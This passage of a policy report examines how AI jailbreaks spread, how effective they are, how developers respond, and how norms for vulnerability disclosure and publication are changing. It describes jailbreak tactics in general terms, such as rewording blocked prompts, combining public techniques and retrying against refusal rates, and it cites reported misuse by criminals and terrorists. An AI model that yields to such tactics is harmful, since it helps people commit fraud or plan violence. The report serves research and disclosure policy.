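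Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 (79%) posted only one. Only 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days, sharing an average of nine each. The busiest account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts to newer models.

Shen and colleagues also counted 131 jailbreak "communities", meaning groups of similar prompts, not people. They calculated how much editing it would take to turn one prompt into another, then used a program to group the closest matches. About 91% of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts. In these small groups, an average of two accounts shared the prompts over 42 days. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copied and varied the prompts that worked, and that the others soon disappeared.

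Until August 2023, most jailbreaks in the collection came from Reddit and Discord. From September, more than 75% came from prompt-collection websites. One site, FlowGPT, accounted for 405 of the year's 1,405 jailbreaks, so the shift may partly reflect that site's growth and the researchers' choice of sites.

Jailbreaks usually reached the websites last, an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The people sharing it had asked each other to keep it off public platforms to avoid detection, so they evidently expected publicity to help the defenders.

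### How well the prompts worked

To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 largest groups. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's rules restricted, and asked every question five times. That made 107,250 samples, which they ran on six models. An attempt counted as a success if the model answered the question instead of refusing or evading it. The table gives some of the results for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT used at the time.

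| Topic | Answered without a jailbreak | With an average jailbreak | With the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Illegal activity | 5% | 52% | 100% |
| Malicious software | 9% | 64% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| All 13 topics | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |

The average across all topics understates how much jailbreaks raised the chance that the model would answer someone planning a crime, because it includes subjects the model would discuss without a jailbreak. The average jailbreak made an answer about political lobbying less likely. The test measured only whether the model answered, not whether the answer was correct or told anyone more than a web search would have.

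Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. The researchers tested fixed versions of the models, so that prompt may not have worked on ChatGPT for all that time. When they tried the prompts on two later versions of GPT-3.5, average success was still 67% on the June version but only 10% on the 6 November version. The first prompt in the oldest large group appeared on 8 January, so OpenAI may have taken as long as ten months to deal with that group.

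Less popular prompts held up slightly better. Their average success fell from 64% to 16%, and three of them still worked more than 80% of the time in November. This fits the idea that OpenAI paid the most attention to the prompts people copied most, although the difference is small.

Some people can write jailbreaks without copying one. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people with varied backgrounds to try, and they often succeeded whether or not they knew much about language models. If ordinary users can do this, a published jailbreak saves them some time but gives them little they couldn't have come up with themselves. This argument applies to the safeguards of the time and gets weaker as jailbreaks become harder to write.

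### What has changed since

For *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues collected 198 different prompts from January to May 2025, 43% of them from Discord and 31% from Reddit. They rewrote each prompt in 71 ways and tested the rewrites on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. About 2% of the attempts produced harmful content, with rates ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

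The 69% and 2% success rates are not comparable, because Gasmi and colleagues put 45% of the responses in a separate category for partial or ambiguous answers, and Shen and colleagues might have counted some of those as successes. Many of the 71 rewritings may also have made a working prompt fail. For one set of 22,152 tests, Gasmi and colleagues report success rates of 11% for low-risk prompts and 17% for moderate-risk ones, which are hard to reconcile with 2% overall. It is safer to conclude only that most public prompts failed on leading models by 2025. Gasmi and colleagues did not monitor prompt-collection websites, so their data can't show whether people had moved back to Discord.

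Ordinary users do not seem to be writing more complex jailbreaks over time. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compares jailbreak attempts with normal chats in more than two million real conversations. The attempts were not much more complex than the chats, and the complexity of the attempts stayed within the same limits over time. The researchers concluded that users were "stuck" at a certain level and that safeguards were improving. In 2023, Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks were about 1.5 times as long as other prompts and getting longer, but length had no clear effect on whether they worked.

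By 2026 some people were treating jailbreaks as a business. According to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a company that tracks threats across online platforms, said people discover jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell their products on Telegram. He said they also promote their work on X, often with links to Discord, but called this last point more a subjective interpretation than a result from data. The only sale the article describes in any detail is of a company's stolen data, so the article is weak evidence of how many people pay for jailbreaks.

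Other security companies have seen jailbreaks offered online. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* reports that jailbreaks for two of Anthropic's Claude models were offered in a Telegram channel, and describes talk of alleged jailbreaks for models that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* draws on more than 7,400 posts about AI from underground forums and Telegram. The themes it lists include jailbreaking, uncensored models and tools that automate attacks. Bitsight describes a move from copied prompts to private distribution, specialised tools and trade in access to AI. All these companies sell protection against such threats, and an advertised jailbreak may not work.

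If there is a market, though, sellers have good reason to keep their best jailbreaks private, as the Discord users did in 2023. A seller loses customers when a jailbreak becomes public and has nothing to sell once the developer blocks it. A collection of public prompts would miss these private jailbreaks, so it probably makes jailbreaks look weaker and shorter-lived than they are.

### From a shared jailbreak to harm

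Many people who share jailbreaks have no harmful purpose. PsyPost's *LLM red teamers* describes research on people who test chatbots' limits, often for fun, and post screenshots of the failures on social media or in closed Discord channels. The research catalogued 35 techniques, so even people testing for fun can produce a good deal of knowledge that others could use.

A screenshot may not prove that a jailbreak worked. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a jailbreaker known as Pliny posted what appeared to be a way past its safeguards. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that some outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that others contained information that was already public. Anthropic had an obvious interest in disputing the jailbreak, but outsiders who saw only the posts could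 not tell who was right.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave relay a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them repair weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. They also say that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. It is unclear from these second-hand reports where the jailbreaks came from. The reported training may involve handing out prompts found online, adapting them, or teaching members to write their own.

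To tie a public jailbreak to real harm, someone would have to find its text in a user's conversations, match it to an earlier post, and learn what the user did with the answer. Developers are in the best position to do the first two. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, and that nobody had told it of a concerning jailbreak of the model that led to a harmful result. That is only mildly reassuring, because the model had been out for three days and a criminal would have no reason to report a jailbreak that worked.

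### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute tests safeguards by having its staff pose as attackers. They look for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to help with a wide range of harmful requests instead of just one. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute said its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined. With these jailbreaks, they could get answers to forbidden questions that were about as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

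The time they needed varied widely. The table combines that report with *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by institute team member Davies (2025), and a later test described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

| What the experts attacked | Harmful topic | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier model | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| A model released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
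| One model, on its best-defended topic | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, on other topics | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, in 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

The first two rows suggest that safeguards became about 40 times harder to break in six months, but part of that increase reflects the time that a published jailbreak saves an attacker. The testers broke the earlier model with a jailbreak that was already public, but had to invent their own for the later one. If they had started from nothing on the earlier model, they would presumably have needed longer than ten minutes.

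Davies calls expert time a rough measure. Help from the developer can also shorten it. For one series of biosecurity tests, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, the reasoning of the programs that monitor for misuse, and models with some protections removed, none of which an outside attacker would have. The institute also expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a jailbreak like the seven-hour one. Yu and colleagues' finding that expertise hardly mattered may therefore no longer apply to the best-defended topics, though it could still apply where an expert needs only ten minutes.

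Davies attributes most of the progress in safeguards to companies' investment in extra training and in classifiers, smaller programs that check what goes into or comes out of the model. Companies have spent the most on a few topics such as biological weapons, which helps to explain why protection is so uneven. The growing intelligence of models does not explain the progress on its own. The institute and the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people attacked many models, and found that the models' scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the differences in their resistance.

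Attackers can also keep using published ideas after developers have blocked the original prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, all made by combining simple techniques that were already public. The same approach apparently did not produce such results in the other two. Public techniques thus still work against some companies' safeguards long after others have learned to resist them.

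The most recent tests had mixed results. According to Penligent, a security company summarising OpenAI's report, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its staff, government testers and outside firms had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Different people tested the two models under different conditions, so the hours don't show how much stronger one company's safeguards were than the other's.

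### How quickly developers respond

A company can change a hosted model for every user at once. But *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining the model is slow and expensive, so its built-in refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate classifier is much quicker to update.

Piet and colleagues measured how often a classifier needs updating. They assembled 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month alone missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining cut the share missed from 4% to 0.3%, with the classifier set to block 0.1% of harmless requests by mistake. After the first month, the classifier labelled its new training examples itself.

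The jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection and from JailbreakChat, a public website where users voted for the ones that worked. Public sharing therefore helped defenders, because jailbreakers had collected and ranked training data for them.

But the method relies on jailbreaks changing gradually, since a classifier that labels its own examples can't learn from an attack it fails to recognise. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers would not write prompts to evade the classifier. To find new kinds of jailbreak, they built a second system that checks whether a suspicious text also gets a model to answer other harmful questions. This system missed more jailbreaks overall than the classifier did, but caught some that the classifier had missed.

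Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the US government responded on 12 June 2026 with export controls. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it took the model offline for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

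Those 19 days are a poor guide to how long a repair takes. The government had to lift its controls before the model could return, and nobody could use the jailbreak while the model was offline. The government order also put more pressure on the developer than most researchers could by publishing.

The danger was probably small in this case. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one demonstration exploit in Amazon's report. According to Willison (2026), Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first programme to pay people for reporting flaws, thought the supposed jailbreak was just a request to fix some code. Still, the model did something Anthropic had meant to block, so this was a jailbreak only if the word covers harmless requests that a cautious safeguard should have stopped.

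OpenAI made other repairs before releasing the model to the public. It reproduced and blocked the specific attacks the institute had found in GPT-5.6, but the institute expected more testing to reveal similar ones. OpenAI also updated its safeguards after the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, though the institute could not verify the final version.

Some jailbreak reports get no visible response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. A company may act on a report without telling the sender, so the lack of a further reply doesn't prove that the jailbreak kept working.

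Bounties, which reward people for finding jailbreaks, should in principle provide much better data. OpenAI and Anthropic both run them for jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. But according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants have to keep their findings confidential, and Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. Participants therefore need the company's permission to reveal how many jailbreaks they found or how long each stayed open.

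These cases are good evidence that developers can close a jailbreak quickly once they know about it, but they don't show that publication makes developers act sooner. Arora and colleagues studied software patches, and a similar study of jailbreaks would need the dates when developers received each report and blocked each technique.

### Narrow fixes and broad ones

OpenAI's November 2023 fix shows the weakness of blocking particular jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 refused even harmless questions, such as a simple sum, when Shen and colleagues combined them with the blocked prompts. Yet without a jailbreak, it answered restricted questions about as often as before, 42% of the time compared with 41%. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard that detected the jailbreaks themselves, without making the model stricter about harmful questions.

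Small changes to the wording were often enough to get past the fix. Rewording raised the average success rate from 10% to as much as 39%, and the most effective prompt's rate from 48% to 86%. Finding a version that did better than the original typically took fewer than ten attempts. Someone who copied an old prompt unchanged would probably have failed, but a persistent user could have made it work again.

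A broader fix stops more variants, but it also blocks people with honest purposes. Anthropic has Fable 5's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the limit still produces nothing dangerous. The classifier it added in June flagged more of programmers' routine requests for help writing and debugging code. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so these users still get some help.

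Even a very accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than jailbreaks, because harmless requests are far more common. Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. A classifier with the error rates that Piet and colleagues achieved would stop 997 of the jailbreaks, but it would also block about 10,000 harmless requests. If the developer made the classifier broader and it wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, or about 100,000, it would catch at most three more jailbreaks of known kinds. The broader classifier would be worthwhile only if it also stopped new kinds of jailbreak, or if a single successful jailbreak could do enormous harm.

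Developers can improve both sides of this trade-off at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while handling harmful ones more safely. It also reports that, in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tests new models against jailbreaks that people found in earlier rounds, which should keep old weaknesses from returning unnoticed.

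The comparison probably makes the newer model look better than it is, because OpenAI designed some of its test prompts to beat older models. To reduce this problem, it generated half the prompts in one set of tests with an automated attacker it had not used in training.

An attacker could still get past a 91.5% refusal rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of producing at least one success. The real chance may be lower, because similar attempts tend to fail together and OpenAI's tests left out the classifiers that protect the model in normal use. OpenAI can also apply stricter limits to accounts that look risky, so an attacker who keeps trying may end up with a less helpful model.

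### Copies that no developer can repair

None of these repairs reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and anyone running a copy can also switch off any separate classifier. In Davies' tests, open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. But UK AISI also found that some hosted models were about as easy to break as open-weight ones, so a developer that hosts its model can protect it but may not.

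According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), researchers at the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found that criminals were exploiting open models, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, for scams, phishing and child sexual abuse material. The summary attributes this to missing safety features and a lack of security on the platforms that run the models. Withholding jailbreaks would not prevent the misuse of models that already lack safeguards.

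A developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. UK AISI cites early evidence that removing certain harmful material from training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills while leaving useful ones intact. It is still unclear how precisely developers can do this, or how well it works in practice.

Safeguards on hosted models can still give defenders more time, as long as those models are more capable than any that attackers can download. When a developer closes a jailbreak in a hosted model, attackers who can run the open-weight GLM 5.3 now lose only the help that GLM 5.3 can't provide.

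## The rules developers, researchers and platforms follow

Late in 2026 several organisations changed how long they keep a flaw secret, because AI had made flaws easier to find and patches easier to turn into exploits. Google's Project Zero shortened its deadlines on 13 November, and Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) three days later. Anthropic's rules cover flaws it finds in other people's software.

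### Shorter deadlines

| | Anthropic's old rule | Anthropic's new rule |
|---|---|---|
| High or critical flaw becomes public | After 90 days | After 30 days |
| Any other flaw becomes public | After 90 days | After 45 days |
| Full technical details follow a patch | After 45 days | After 30 days |
| Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator if nobody answers | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Flaw already under attack becomes public | After 7 days | After 7 days |

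The new windows apply to flaws that Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027. They delay the explanation of a flaw and any instructions for exploiting it. Users still get 30 days to install a patch before Anthropic publishes the details, whereas Project Zero now publishes at its deadline even if the patch came out the day before.

Anthropic will agree on a longer schedule for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Its policy does not cover flaws that an AI model has reported but no person has checked.

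Anthropic gives rediscovery as its main reason. A 90-day window made sense when a flaw would probably stay private for months, but when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery, but its announcement gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how long a typical flaw now stays secret.

The chance that attackers will find a flaw on their own would not by itself justify shortening the window from 90 days to 30. In the Slotbook example, suppose that attackers find the flaw after 50 days on average and that the maker patches it on day 80. With a 90-day window, the expected harm is about 40 units. With a 30-day window, the days before publication add only about 7 units, but each day after publication without a patch adds 10. The shorter window therefore does less harm only if it gets the maker to patch the flaw by about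 day 33. Even if attackers needed just ten days on average, the maker would have to patch it by about day 35. A 30-day window is therefore justified only if it makes makers work much faster, or if so many attackers already know about the flaw that publishing it adds little harm.

Anthropic says models can now help makers do that by helping to write the fixes. But it had not published some of the high and critical flaws it reported under the old policy, even though they had passed the 90-day limit. It is giving the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days before it lists the flaws on a public dashboard. A maker who misses one deadline without consequences has less reason to worry about the next.

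Short disclosure windows date back to at least 2000, when Menke reported in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* that CERT/CC would adopt that limit in November, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC still uses it, with exceptions for active attacks, unusually serious or trivial threats, and changes to standards. By contrast, the security company VulnCheck gives vendors 120 days under a policy it last revised in March 2026. It may tell its own customers about the flaw in the meantime, which creates the kind of insider group that made Schneier uneasy in 2001.

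Most of the evidence that disclosure deadlines work comes from deadlines longer than 30 days, such as Project Zero's 90-day one, so it can't show how many vendors would meet a 30-day limit.

### Whether maintainers can keep up

Setting a deadline doesn't give maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, more time to do the work. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) use "bugonomics" for the costs of finding, proving, prioritising and fixing flaws. They argue that AI has made reports easy to produce, but people still have to check them, review the patches and ship the updates. In open-source projects, many of those people are volunteers.

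Their best evidence comes from Firefox. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the browser's code and sent Mozilla 112 reports in early 2026. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those highly severe. Its staff therefore had about five reports to read for each vulnerability, though the other 90 may have included ordinary bugs worth fixing.

Pesoli and colleagues assume, without having measured it, that checking a report takes between half an hour and two hours. At that rate, the 112 reports would take 56 to 224 hours. A company can assign a team to them, but a volunteer with five hours a week would need at least 11 weeks, far longer than a 30-day window allows. Mozilla, which is well staffed, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 alone, with the help of automated testing it had already built.

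The number of reports keeps growing. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run in which AI agents confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which could give someone with an ordinary account more control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. The agents also wrote a patch for each flaw, which saves maintainers some work, but someone still has to decide whether to trust it.

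Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, made a related objection in October. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process that people run and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same case in Spanish. Experts still have to confirm each flaw, judge its real effect, write a reliable fix and tell operators how to protect themselves. Red Hat has an interest in coordination because its business depends on hearing about flaws early enough to prepare fixes for its customers. Its point about the work needed to fix a flaw is still sound, because a hurried patch can be incomplete, as one of PHP's was.

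Anthropic accepts that shorter windows may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include guidance with each report, to add a patch where possible, and to agree on a pace before sending one project many findings. If Pesoli and colleagues are right about where work accumulates, these promises could matter more than the length of the window. Nobody has yet published data on whether including a patch with a report gets fixes to users sooner.

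### Publishing the fix but not the exploit

Some open-source projects now keep fewer flaws secret. The developers of curl, a program that many other programs use to transfer data, ask people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so anyone can read how such a flaw works before a fix exists. Serious flaws stay private until a release is ready, and the developers put the fix in public code no more than 48 hours before that release. An attacker who watches the code therefore gets at most two days, compared with the median of 19 days that Xiao and colleagues found for Firefox.

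In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) urges other projects to copy curl. Developers who work on a fix in secret can't run their usual public tests or ask the community to review it, and they must keep track of who knows what about each flaw. Bressers thinks volunteers should not have to work this way on dull flaws when people report hundreds of vulnerabilities a day. Bressers calls the expected benefits speculation and concedes that a critical flaw left in public for months might help attackers.

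curl avoids that last danger only if its developers judge severity correctly. Microsoft's ratings were a poor guide in Anthropic's Windows test. Attackers can also combine flaws, so two minor ones may do more damage together than either could alone.

Since May 2026, the Linux kernel's developers have asked reporters to treat any bug found with AI's help as public. According to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, they did so because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". In the mailing-list discussion *Documentation*, one developer argued that a bug found with standard AI tools is by definition not secret. Another thought this only "99.9% true", because luck and the way a person questions the tool still matter a lot.

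*Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes how the developers later tidied up these rules. The fix goes to a public mailing list, with a message that leaves out how to exploit the bug. The reproducer, meaning the code or steps that trigger the bug, goes to the maintainers privately. When the developers do keep a bug secret, they usually do so for no more than seven days.

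Linux reveals that a flaw exists and, to anyone who can read the fix, how it works, but it withholds the recipe and the tool. Posting the fix publicly lets automated tests and other programmers check it before anyone merges it, and a private fix would miss those checks. Withholding the recipe protects users less now that AI agents can sometimes write one from the fix. But if several people really do find each bug on the same day, keeping the flaw secret wouldn't protect users much either. Rudra expects a few more kernel releases to show how well the rules work.

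### Telling some defenders first

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline. OpenAI reports flaws privately and usually publishes them only with the software maker's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the maker doesn't answer or doesn't act with reasonable care.

In October 2026 it added a plan for critical flaws in very widely used software, based on its experience with PHP2Shell. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* announced the plan on the day the PHP patches were released. Zorz (2026) sets out the plan's five stages in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*.

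| Stage | Who takes part | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintainers, researchers and technical partners | Confirm the flaw, write a fix, and use AI models to look for ways around it |
| 2 | Organisations that need a head start | Adapt the fix to older versions, test temporary protections and write filters against attacks |
| 3 | Governments | Join the response; for PHP, these included the White House and CISA |
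| 4 | More distributors, hosting companies and operators | Prepare once the fix and the plan for disclosure are settled |
| 5 | Everyone | Install the patch with the help of published guidance |

The public gets no details of a vulnerability until the patch ships, but software maintainers may tell selected organisations earlier. They consider whether an organisation protects others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Each organisation gets only what its job requires, which may be a few signs of an attack to watch for or everything, including a complete working exploit.

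The hard part is deciding how many people to tell about a flaw before it becomes public. Red Hat describes two Linux flaws from 2026 whose disclosure went wrong in opposite ways. The researchers who found one, Copy Fail, told the kernel's developers but not the companies that distribute Linux, so those companies had no time to prepare. Somebody leaked the other, Dirty Frag, so Hyunwoo Kim, who found it, had to publish the details before anyone had written a patch. The PHP response involved a large group and also had a leak. It still had few known victims, but that may be more because the flaw was hard to exploit than because of the plan.

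OpenAI also hasn't decided how long the secret period should last. CERT/CC's 45-day limit constrains slow vendors, and the theory of disclosure suggests that some limit is useful. OpenAI would reconsider the schedule if slow repairs put users at greater risk, but a vendor can't plan around that condition as it can around a date. Zorz reports that OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators for advice on the length of this period, and on whether governments or operators should ever use a flaw to break back into their own systems and patch them.

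### Where people can post exploits and tutorials

Researchers often publish exploits on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers share code. In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed and patched ProxyLogon, a set of flaws that Chinese state-sponsored groups were using to break into its Exchange email servers. About a week later, a researcher worked out an exploit from the patches and uploaded it to GitHub, according to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021). The Hacker News (2021) reported that GitHub removed the exploit, citing its acceptable use policies and how recently the flaws had been disclosed.

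The removal angered many researchers, partly because GitHub's owner had also made the faulty product. Tenable's *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* complained that defenders could no longer study the exploit while attackers kept using the flaws on a huge scale. Tenable sells security products and wanted the code for its own work. Its complaint shows that the removal had a downside. The removal may still have helped, because no one can tell from the continuing attacks how many more people would have joined in if the code had stayed up.

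GitHub then asked for comments on a draft rule that would have let it restrict an exploit if it received reports of abuse while maintainers were still working on a fix. Most commenters disliked the changes, according to SecurityWeek. Jason Lang, a security consultant, objected that GitHub would be policing what counts as harm, and that the draft's wording could cover all of Metasploit, a toolkit that both testers and intruders use.

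GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced a more permissive policy that June. GitHub now leaves exploits up unless someone is using the code or the page hosting it directly in an active attack campaign. It therefore allows notices, explanations, recipes and most tools, and restricts a tool only because of how people are using it through GitHub.

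There is no good evidence on whether this rule reduces attacks. Cyentia's finding that attackers favour flaws with published code suggests that removing code could help, but the code may not have caused the attacks. One website also could not have stopped all the tools that people posted for July's WordPress flaw. Removing code also hurts defenders, because a published exploit can help everyone involved decide which repairs to make first, according to *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*.

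YouTube's policy on harmful content has for years barred videos that show people how to use computers to steal passwords, compromise personal data or seriously harm others, but it allows educational videos. The distinction is hard to apply because a lesson in testing a wireless network looks much the same whether or not the viewer owns the network. In July 2019 YouTube removed a video from a channel on which Kody Kinzie taught security techniques, and penalised the channel. It then restored the video and called the removal a mistake.

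The National Crime Agency's findings on young offenders give platforms some reason to act, but nobody has tested whether removing a video prevents any crimes. A platform could test this by changing which hacking videos it recommends to randomly chosen users, though it would see only what they watched next, not whether they attacked anyone.

### What the law requires

Most of these rules are voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires a maker to notify officials when it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. The maker has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. These duties apply from 11 September 2026.

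The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public. The law doesn't restrict teaching at any level, but it requires companies to disclose that a flaw exists and some of how it works, possibly before they have a patch. In 2023 a group of security experts warned in an open letter that a government collection of unpatched flaws would attract spies. The risk is smaller than if companies had to report every flaw, because at least one attacker already knows about the flaws they must report.

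It is too early to tell whether the duty speeds up repairs. If officials published even a summary of the reports, it could at least supply the dates of first attacks, which public records usually lack.

China's rules, which took effect in September 2021, cover more flaws. Makers must report a flaw in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone is exploiting it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a patch. They also may not publish tools designed to exploit a flaw, or share an unpublished one with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who found something like PHP2Shell could tell PHP's developers, but probably couldn't warn the American companies that distribute PHP.

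An engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, to its American maintainers, but the company did not promptly tell the ministry. In response, the ministry suspended a partnership with the business for six months in December 2021.

China's rules keep attack instructions and tools from the public, but they also give the state early knowledge of flaws that it could use for spying. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* argued that the requirement to report flaws to the state had probably contributed to a rise in zero-day exploitation by Chinese state groups. The timing fits, but those groups were also growing more skilled, and Microsoft could not see how they had learned of each flaw. No public evidence shows that the rules have made Chinese users safer.

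### Reporting and publishing jailbreaks

Jailbreaks fall outside most of this system. Software flaws are entered in a public catalogue, the CVE list, which lets researchers count them. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its policy for that catalogue and asks people to report them through separate channels. As a result, there is no public list from which to calculate how quickly developers fix jailbreaks.

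Bounties could fill part of this gap, but the terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe keep participants from revealing even that a jailbreak exists. This restriction applies at the lowest of the four levels. Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most software flaws, because variants of a fixed jailbreak may still work and the bounties concern weapons that could kill many people. But a company could publish how many jailbreaks it received and how long each went unfixed without revealing any prompts.

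Governments have begun to discourage blanket secrecy about software vulnerabilities. In July 2026, agencies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. SecureWorld's *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that the guidance advises companies not to make researchers sign blanket confidentiality agreements, because these damage trust and keep the rest of the industry from learning. The guidance is voluntary and concerns ordinary vulnerabilities, but the same reasoning applies to a jailbreak that a developer has already fixed.

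Higher rewards might bring in more reports. Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that OpenAI now pays up to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws. A large payment gives a finder a reason to accept confidentiality and perhaps not to sell the flaw to criminals. The curl project has a stated policy of paying nothing.

Testers also worry about the law. The US Justice Department tells federal prosecutors to decline cases when the evidence shows good-faith security research. TechInformed points out that this is internal guidance and gives researchers no right they could enforce in court. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, notes that the agencies' July guidance includes wording companies can use to promise good-faith researchers protection from legal action (safe harbour).

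For people who test AI models, losing an account may be the more immediate threat, because trying a jailbreak usually breaks the company's terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend good-faith testers. Good faith is hard to recognise, because a person who asks a chatbot for help with a poison sends much the same text whether they plan to report the answer or use it. Registering testers in advance would help, but it would exclude amateurs, who wrote most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected.

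*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group of colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and a centre that would pass reports to every developer affected. The centre would do for jailbreaks roughly what CERT/CC does for software. It would have helped the researchers whose character strings worked on several companies' models, because they had to contact each company separately. But as with OpenAI's second stage, each additional recipient is another possible source of leaks. The papers don't test whether either proposal would lead to faster fixes.

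Jailbreak researchers follow no common rule. Maple and colleagues revealed that weaknesses existed but withheld recipes and tools. Zou and colleagues, who developed the character strings, told the affected companies first and then published their method with working code in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They argued that the method was simple and that any determined team would have found it.

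There is some evidence both for printing a jailbreak's exact wording and for only describing it. Piet and colleagues trained their classifier on published prompts, but attackers can keep using public techniques against developers who don't learn from them. Nobody has compared what happens to similar jailbreaks when some authors print the wording and others only describe it.

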